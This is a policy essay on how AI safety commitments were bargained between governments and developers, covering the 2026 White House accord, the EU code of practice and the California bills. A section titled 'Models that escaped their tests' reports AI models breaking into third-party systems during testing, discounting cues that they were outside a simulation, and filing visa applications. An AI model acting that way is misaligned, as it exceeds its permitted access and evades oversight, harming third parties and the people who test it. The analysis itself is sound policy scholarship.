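On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed an agreement under which each company will hire an outside auditor. In the earlier example of a state and a firm choosing an audit rule, letting the firm pick its own auditor benefited the firm most and the state least. The agreement is voluntary, and nobody announced a penalty for breaking it. Since a firm can buy an audit without an agreement and a government can seek a law requiring one, it is not obvious why either side needed a signed document.

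### From early access to self-policing

In a June executive order, Trump asked developers to give the government early access to frontier models before releasing them more widely. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that compliance was voluntary and that the order followed months of infighting in the administration. An earlier draft would have given the government much longer to review each model.

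Officials then began negotiating release standards with the companies. The standards would set benchmarks and timelines for advanced models and clarify who could use them in the United States and abroad. In early July, an announcement seemed about a week away.

The September agreement covers none of these subjects. Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", though its own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI.

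Over the summer, the negotiations shifted from what the companies would show the government to what they would check themselves. Perhaps the government had little to threaten them with. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump opposed federal legislation and promised on the day of the signing never to "stifle" the technology. Or perhaps he wanted light rules all along and had no reason to threaten the companies. The longer review in the first draft suggests that some officials wanted stricter rules than he did, so the government may have settled much of the bargain internally before it met the companies.

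### The four steps

The account closest to the document's wording is webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company promised to:

1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways;
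2. empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults;
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board of directors to oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

Large companies already check their accounts in roughly this way. That probably made the arrangement stand out as a solution, because boards and officials understood it before anyone proposed it for AI. From 2017 to 2020, Jay Clayton, who chairs the government's AI task force, ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices company accounts.

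An accountant checks a company's books against standards that the company did not write, and in the United States a public board inspects the accountants who audit listed companies. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A firm with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain if companies had to buy them.

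The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve. This leaves the companies with much of the power to change the rules that bind them.

On later legislation, the document says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". It does not specify who would decide this or when, so the signatories could read it differently. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start". Amodei used the same words, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. Oran Young and Osherenko noted that simple formulas often win agreement by leaving such differences for later.

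### What "morally binding" meant

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", which in practice meant that it had no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Hours before the text came out, House Speaker Mike Johnson had spoken of "consequences" for companies that fall short (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*), but the text created no new regulatory requirements.

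A voluntary commitment with no penalty of its own can still have some force. The government buys AI, issues permits and grants export licences, so it can disadvantage a company that embarrasses it. General law applies too. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies to deal with misuse. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive their customers. A firm that advertised an independent audit but never had one might therefore break consumer law without breaking any rule in the accord. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the commission in 2025, is a vice chair of the AI task force.

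That task force has since made the accord somewhat more concrete. On 15 October it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days to work out how the government should handle rapid AI development. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. On 3 December the task force met the six signatories, with SpaceX representing xAI, which it had absorbed. They agreed on the first deadlines.

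By 6 December none of these deadlines had arrived, so nobody could yet judge whether the companies would keep their word. The wording varies in firmness. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They must hire auditors by the end of December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

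### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Much of the accord has precedents. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more joined later. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, partly with independent experts; to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) from theft; and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do.

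In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure severe risks. They agreed to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also commits them to assign internal roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources for keeping these promises.

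| Step in the 2026 accord | Closest earlier promise | Deadline agreed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Tests for biological and cyber risks (2023); risk thresholds (2024) | Roadmap by 31 December; minimum internal standards by 31 January |
| Internal team | Assigned roles and resources (2024) | 31 December |
| External auditor | Testing partly by independent experts (2023); openness to outsiders, including governments (2024) | Hired by 31 December |
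| Board committee | Internal accountability frameworks (2024) | Aim to meet by 31 January |

The accord states more clearly than its predecessors who in a company is responsible, but it is vaguer about what would be too dangerous. Its four steps set no thresholds and do not commit companies to hold back a model or publish anything. Its membership is also narrower. Microsoft and Amazon, which Nordot lists among the sixteen companies at Seoul, did not sign in 2026, and neither did any company from outside the United States.

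In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored the sixteen companies that had signed the White House commitments on what they had disclosed about keeping each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. A company that protected its weights well but never mentioned it would also have scored zero, so the study measures openness better than security. But a promise does little to reassure outsiders if they cannot tell whether the firm kept it.

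The Seoul record is also mixed. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By that spring, the evaluation organisation METR had counted published safety policies from twelve of the twenty companies that had signed. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and took weeks to publish details of its safety tests. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them. This exchange shows two of the practical signs of a working regime that Levy and colleagues proposed, since the parliamentarians appealed to the rules and Google did not deny that the rules applied. By that standard, the Seoul commitments were weak but not wholly ignored.

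### What each side gained

Much of the benefit for the companies was that the accord put no new legal duties on them. It also gives future lawmakers a ready-made text that the companies have already accepted. The legal scholar Chesterman (2026) observes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals in practice. A clause that mentions laws without describing any suits that position well. It is less clear whether the accord also delayed legislation. Duball calls it a stopgap, but Congress was already at an impasse, so the delay might have happened anyway.

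The companies also had reputations to protect. That week a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Refusing to sign might make a company look worse, though signing a promise that five other firms also signed does not make it look safer than its rivals. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and evidently thought they could withstand any harm from staying out.

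Signing may also have given firms some assurance about their rivals. A developer may accept slower releases or more expensive controls if it believes that its rivals will too, and Huang spoke at the White House of developers "moving together as one". But the auditors report to each company's own board, so a rival will learn that a firm has an auditor but perhaps not what the auditor found. That knowledge could be enough if every firm prefers caution when the others are cautious. It does little if some would secretly cut corners, and Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that firms find it harder to restrain each other when they cannot see what happens before deployment.

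The meeting also linked AI safety to the construction of data centres. Trump said the executives had agreed to reduce local opposition by giving more money to schools or taking steps to lower energy costs. This part of the bargain needed no threats, because the companies want to build data centres and the government wants them to build in America.

The government gained speed and political credit, because it could announce an answer to public fears about AI without waiting for a vote in Congress. It gained much less information than it had asked for in June, because the four steps do not give officials early access to models or copies of the auditors' reports. That omission mainly hurts people who took no part in the negotiations. Alex Pascal, who directs a research centre on technology and society at Harvard, told NPR that the American public bears the harm from unsafe decisions by AI developers,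 and that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce it. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the accord more favourably, as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation.

### Do firms sign only what they already do?

Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies had already adopted or promised some of the accord's measures. A signature might therefore reflect a firm's existing behaviour without changing it. Political scientists have long debated the same problem with treaties. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states comply with most treaties because most treaties require little of them. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments tended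 to comply with it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that much of the difference between these governments and others came from which governments had chosen to accept the rule.

An invented example shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. Signing a commitment to hold audits is worth 3 to a firm, in goodwill and reduced pressure from legislators. Firm A gains 1 from audits whether or not it signs, because its customers like them. Audits would leave firm B worse off by 1 and firm C by 4, after counting their benefits. A firm that signs and then skips the audits expects to lose *r* in reputation and legal trouble.

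| Expected loss from breaking the promise (*r*) | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Signs, audits as before | Signs, breaks promise | Signs, breaks promise |
| 2 | Signs, audits as before | Signs, starts audits | Signs, breaks promise |
| 5 | Signs, audits as before | Signs, starts audits | Does not sign |

When *r* rises from 2 to 5, the share of signatories that comply rises from two-thirds to all of them, but only because firm C no longer signs. No firm changes how it behaves. A high rate of compliance is therefore poor evidence that a commitment works, and a long list of signatories may mean that breaking the promise has few consequences. Better evidence would come from firms like B, which acts differently because it signed.

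One rough way to find firms like B is to check when each signatory of the Seoul commitments published its framework. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so a few days before the summit, so these three promised what they were already doing. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, within days of the Paris deadline. They are unlikely to have all chosen that fortnight without a deadline, which suggests that the commitment changed what they published, although European officials were also drafting rules for such models at the time and this may have had some influence.

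Publishing a policy is easier than following it. On the day the companies signed the 2026 accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI had signed both the 2023 and 2024 commitments and had the highest score in the study by Wang and colleagues.

The chemical industry has a longer record of voluntary commitments. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in the Indian city of Bhopal in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members had improved no faster than other chemical firms, and if anything more slowly. They blamed the lack of explicit sanctions. The code did not then require outside certification, so the AI accord has an advantage, provided its auditors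 are independent and someone acts on their findings.

The evidence suggests that voluntary commitments can change conduct that outsiders can easily check, such as publishing a document by a certain date. There is much less evidence that they change conduct inside companies. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, so the signatories will probably do it on time.

### Models that escaped their tests

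In 2026 several companies disclosed that AI models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. An OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and Duball credits this incident with starting the push for safety measures. Meta had disclosed an incident by early August. By 10 September Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed third parties' systems without permission. In an assessment published that month, Anthropic said that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, and that the models discounted evidence that they were not. *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (Euronews, 2026) reports that, in the week before the accord, OpenAI revealed that an agent had hacked an Australian government website during testing.

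Some of the evidence supports Oran Young's claim that an outside shock can break a stalemate. The July talks aimed for an announcement within days, but the signed agreement came only after a summer of disclosures. The first of the four steps refers to models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) connects this wording to the disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

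The timing fits less well in other respects. Most of the disclosures came after the June order and the July talks, so they cannot explain why the two sides started negotiating. Chesterman notes that worries about cybersecurity after the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview were already changing attitudes by the middle of the year. That release could also count as a shock, but the hypothesis would be almost impossible to disprove if every striking new model did. In September, Amodei also called for slower development, with support from several of his rivals, and opposition to data centres grew. Any of these might have prompted a meeting at the White House.

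Oran Young thought that a shock reminds the parties of what they have in common, but it could instead weaken one side. The hacks led to a class-action suit against OpenAI and louder demands for regulation, which presumably made the companies less comfortable without an agreement. If that had been the main effect, the government should have obtained better terms than it asked for in June, but it obtained less access to models. It seems more likely that both sides needed a visible response quickly and chose one that was easy for both to accept.

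The link between cause and effect is clearer in a smaller episode in October. According to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, the State Department disclosed that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, and this soon led the task force to tell companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour. But the government issued this instruction itself, so the episode shows that a shock can move officials to act and is little evidence of whether shocks help parties agree.

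No comparable accident preceded the commitments of 2023 and 2024. This fits Oran Young's model, in which shocks help but are not required. Chesterman, by contrast, argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, and cites the League of Nations, the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The voluntary commitments don't refute his claim, because they are not a major institutional change. His last example suggests that a crisis may take a long time to have its effect, since the atomic agency began work twelve years after Hiroshima.

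### Firms as parties to the bargain

In the September accord, six companies signed beside a president and made promises about systems that only they could inspect. This looks different from the theory of institutional bargaining, which treats states as the members of regimes and companies as interested bystanders. Chesterman argues that a small number of private companies decide what frontier AI to build, how fast, with which safeguards and when to release it. States keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure, key supplies and the companies themselves. Each side therefore needs something the other has, which is the usual starting point for a bargain.

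Several parts of Oran Young's model apply to the accord. Each signatory had to consent, and both sides were divided internally, as the White House infighting and the ignored warnings at OpenAI show. The negotiators also settled for a workable text instead of searching for the best one. However, unanimity was required only among the signatories, since the accord took effect without Microsoft and Amazon. Treaties can also take effect without some states, which are free not to join.

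His argument about shared uncertainty applies poorly here, because the companies know far more than the officials about their models, costs and past failures. Trump told reporters that it is very hard for an outsider to "get into these models". A government with less information may accept the companies' account of what is feasible, and the accord's reliance on internal controls is consistent with that.

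Companies are also less permanent than states. xAI signed in September, and by December the White House was dealing with SpaceX. Inflection, one of the seven firms that made the July 2023 commitments, lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024. A state normally remains bound by its treaties when its government changes, but when a company's researchers and models move elsewhere, the new owner can choose whether to adopt the company's voluntary promises.

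Promises by companies may be easier to enforce than promises by states. A company can be sued by its customers, its shareholders and the people it harms, whereas no court can compel a great power to admit inspectors. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots. Lawyers may cite the four steps as evidence of what a careful developer ought to do, and a company that ignored its own auditor would then have trouble defending itself. The companies may therefore have agreed to a stricter standard than they intended.

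Oran Young's model applies best to companies while the government chooses to bargain with them as equals. States in the model can refuse a rule and remain free of it, but a company can do so only as long as nobody with authority over it imposes the rule.

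## What changes when a government can legislate without the firms' consent?

When a legislature is ready to act, a company that refuses a deal must obey whatever law it passes. The legal scholars Robert Mnookin and Lewis Kornhauser called this kind of negotiation "bargaining in the shadow of the law" in a 1979 article on divorce. Most couples settle out of court, but each spouse has some idea of what a judge would award and so has little reason to accept much less.

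When a government can legislate without the firms' consent, an AI developer's disagreement payoff is the value of operating under the rule that will apply if talks fail. The government's fallback also improves, but it is not always good, because officials may have to write that rule without knowing what the developer knows.

### Why the government still negotiates

Suppose a government wants a developer to test its models for dangerous abilities.

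| Outcome | Payoff to the government | Payoff to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 |
| Law written without the developer's help | 5 | −6 |
| Rule worked out with the developer | 7 | −3 |

The government and the developer both prefer a negotiated rule to a law written without the developer's help, because the developer knows which tests find real faults and which waste time. But the developer would rather have no rule at all, so it will help write one only if it thinks a law is likely.

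Let *q* be the chance that the law passes if the talks fail. The developer's disagreement payoff is −6*q*, so it accepts the negotiated rule only if *q* is above 1/2. If lobbying cuts *q* from 0.6 to 0.4, the most the developer will give up falls from 3.6 to 2.4, and the government has to weaken the rule to get the developer's consent. A developer can therefore gain by publicly opposing a law while helping to draft the negotiated rule.

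The developer's knowledge also gives it leverage, because officials who need its help to write a better rule may have to offer something in return. Governments can reduce this dependence by hiring people who understand the models and compelling developers to hand over documents, and the European Union has tried both.

### Drafting the European code

The EU already had a law when its talks with developers began. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act left the practical details to a voluntary code of practice. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, could write binding rules instead.

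Thirteen independent experts drafted the code. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including developers, small businesses, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups, according to a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. They missed a May target, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. They delivered the final text on 10 July, about three weeks before the developers' duties began.

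In April 2025 the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that developers had attended special workshops with the experts, while other participants had far less opportunity to influence the text. Such workshops are a sensible way to learn what developers know, but they also give developers more chances to argue for lighter duties.

The first draft of the code would have required developers to assess large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The third only required them to consider it. Under the final code, they must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The change looks like a concession to companies, which had complained that the drafts went beyond the Act. It also has a technical rationale, because discrimination often depends on how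 a customer uses a model, which the developer may not be able to test in advance.

### Who signed, and what they got

Some 26 companies initially signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 that have signed all three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not the large Chinese developers.

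xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright provisions an overreach. It must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements on copyright and transparency. Meta refused to sign at all. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Meta still had to comply with the law after refusing to sign the code, so the companies were choosing between two ways of complying. The Commission made signing the easier option by promising signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), it said it would focus on whether signatories kept to the code. Companies that did not sign could expect more requests for information, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually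 Have?* Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code.

This helps explain why so many companies signed a code that is more demanding than most voluntary commitments. It also means that the number of signatures is weak evidence of goodwill. Meta may have declined to sign because it judged that heavier scrutiny would be less of a burden than the code's detailed commitments, or that the Commission would not use its powers against it.

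### Enforcement after August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could ask developers about their compliance but not punish them. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes, take a model off the market and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3 per cent of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Enforcement starts in August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025.

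Even these powers leave room to bargain. Before ordering a company to do something, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with it. If the company offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. This procedure partly solves the commitment problem. EU competition officials settle many of their cases in a similar way.

The European Commission presented the change in August as modest. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical talks with developers the Commission's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. An office of that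 size has to rely heavily on what developers choose to explain, so the Commission may have had little alternative to starting with talks.

Enforcement could also harm Europe. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". A developer that expects such threats to deter the EU will lower its estimate of *q*, which for Europe is now the chance of enforcement.

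Companies can try to change the law as well. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European firms, including Mistral AI, asked the EU to suspend parts of the AI Act for two years. The EU later postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models nevertheless began on time, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

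The first serious test came from the summer's hacks by OpenAI and Anthropic models. In October the Commission asked both companies for information about the breaches and whether any victims were in the EU, and both replied. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the answers on 6 December, although Bloomberg had reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

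The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the breaches might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned this reading. If they are right, the Commission's powers are weakest during testing, when these models caused the damage.

Both companies had signed the code and still faced an inquiry. Through it, the Commission has at least obtained written answers that the companies may one day have to defend, whereas the American accord gives officials no right to see the auditors' reports. What the Commission does with the answers will determine whether it can also change how companies run their tests.

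### What California gave up

The American bargaining began in the states. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener to prevent disasters caused by the largest AI models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, and legislators made several of them. They removed a proposed state agency from the bill and allowed financial penalties only in cases of actual or imminent harm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

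Wiener returned the next year with SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025.

| Subject | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; fullest duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban; developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks |
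| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, 30 per cent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

For a model whose training used $100 million of computing, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53. More importantly, SB 1047 would have prohibited certain conduct, while SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Its requirements came close to what developers had already promised. In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic listed similar safety policies at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and argued that without a law, competition could tempt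 companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. On this account, the law solves an assurance problem by giving each company reason to expect that its competitors will keep their commitments too.

Newsom had objected that SB 1047 applied only to the largest and most expensive models, whatever their use. SB 53 also singles out models by the computing used to train them, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so that objection does not explain why he signed it. He probably signed because SB 53 imposed lighter duties and he could now point to support for it. Wiener had used the work of an expert panel that Newsom convened, co-led by the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li. Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse the bill, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had opposed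 SB 1047, praised SB 53's "respect for technical reality".

The most revealing loss from SB 53 was its audit requirement, which legislators removed in September 2025, shortly before the final vote (*Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*). Expert advice does not explain the cut well, because Newsom's panel had favoured outside verification. A year later, six companies agreed at the White House to hire outside auditors, which suggests that audits had been feasible but unwelcome.

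### Who may override the states?

Congress can pass a federal law that displaces state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. Developers want this partly because one rule is cheaper to follow than fifty, and partly because it strengthens their bargaining position. While Congress is deadlocked, the states are the only American legislatures likely to pass binding rules, so preemption removes the threat that gives companies a reason to negotiate. Its effect on safety depends on what replaces the state laws.

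The first attempt to override state AI laws, a ban on state AI regulation in a budget bill, offered almost nothing in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, Trump signed an executive order that directed federal agencies to identify and challenge burdensome state laws. An important deadline under the order passed on 11 March 2026 with states still waiting for clarity, according to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that no president or agency can erase a state's law, and it has contested every federal move to override state AI laws since the order, as Broadband Breakfast reports in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

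In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a more balanced exchange in the House of Representatives. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a 269-page draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In return, developers would face federal rules on disclosure, incident reports, whistleblowers and outside verification. The time limit would give companies a reason to keep the federal system working, because states could legislate again when it ran out.

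Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought this was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but that it was harmful on balance because it overrode state law too broadly. By then New York had a frontier AI law and Illinois had passed a bill. With each new state law, Congress has to offer more in exchange for an override.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced their frontier AI provisions in July as the FRONTIER Act. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were writing another bill, which her sources considered the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Neither had become law by early December. In November, the Democrats won control of both chambers, starting in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the conflicting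 state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are now more likely. Companies that want a lenient federal law therefore have reason to push for one before January, while Democrats who want a strict law have reason to wait until they take control.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The 37-page text was unfinished, with blanks for the penalties. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models for 45 days*, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describe its main terms:

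- The Department of Commerce would oversee developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, with a further test of $500 million in revenue.
- Outside evaluators would assess the largest developers' models every 180 days. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result.
- An evaluator would have 72 hours to tell Commerce about an imminent risk.
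- Commerce could stop a model only by persuading a federal court in Washington, which could suspend it for an initial 45 days. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control.
- States would lose the power to set their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluation. They would keep their laws on matters such as child safety and civil rights.

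*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. FRONTIER would set standards for evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock predicted that auditors would then compete to offer the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. The Commerce Department would also have no power to set standards for evaluators later, or to define a safe model. With the state laws gone, only Congress could tighten the rules.

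Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected to the draft's court procedure. Before blocking a model, the judge would have to consider how the order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model in use. Calvin also thought the draft would probably make dangerous models harder to stop than they are under existing law, because it would prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending them.

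Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied within days in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino explained that congressional offices had asked to see the company's ideas as a bill. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to give states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators and ensuring that developers can shut their models down. He wanted courts to guard against abuse of the blocking power, but agreed that the standard must not be so high that nobody can ever use it. He also accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds for deaths and damage, which came from California law.

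The draft bill uses the same figures that California chose for a disclosure law. A high threshold in California's law means only that developers have less to publish, but in the draft bill the figures would determine when the government may stop a model.

Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objected that the government must be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards. He added that it had in effect already done this to Anthropic's Fable 5, without a proper procedure and with lasting damage to relations with allies. The Fable 5 episode suggests another motive for the draft. If the alternative to a statute is an administration that blocks models as it pleases, Anthropic may value a court's protection more than it fears the bill's other duties. Hashim similarly sees the draft as the work of a company trying to protect itself after the executive branch targeted it.

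EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that Amodei said on 7 December that he had not read the legislative text and that his team had gone beyond its task. If so, Anthropic was as internally divided as many governments are in negotiations. The draft may still affect the outcome, because lawmakers now know what one of the most safety-minded developers was prepared to put in writing, and its rivals can treat those terms as the most they should have to accept.

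### What five companies ask for

The draft was also weaker than Anthropic's public position. In June the company had proposed letting governments block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", with penalties tied to worldwide revenue (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). It had also urged Congress not to override state laws without a "rigorous" federal law. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares Anthropic's proposal with those of four other developers.

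| Company | Control over new models | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency that can test models and block their release | Assessors assigned at random |
| Microsoft (2023 proposal) | Licences for models and for the data centres that train them | Testing as part of licensing |
| OpenAI | A stronger federal testing centre; no position on whether it could stop a release | Independent audits |
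| Google | Developers certify themselves to a body that industry funds and government supervises | Annual audits, at first of whether a company followed its own process |
| Meta | No review before release; government gets partly trained models and technical staff during training | None mentioned |

All five companies would give the government more information or expertise than it has now. Anthropic and Microsoft would also accept someone outside the company being able to refuse a release, Google and Meta would not, and OpenAI leaves the question open. Meta's offer comes closest to simply trading information for freedom. Mark Zuckerberg argues that America could lose its lead if a release is delayed by even a month.

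OpenAI proposes "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar rules that later become a national standard. OpenAI can support this approach and still oppose any state that goes further. In Massachusetts, it objected to the AI provisions of a bill that Anthropic supported and suggested a requirement like one in Illinois, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

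Disagreement among developers helps a legislature, because when one large developer supports a bill, its rivals find it harder to argue that nobody could comply.

### Capture or expertise?

Economists speak of "regulatory capture" when rules end up serving the industry they are supposed to control. In AI policy, some critics charge that leading developers want strict rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, while others charge that these developers want rules too weak to constrain anyone.

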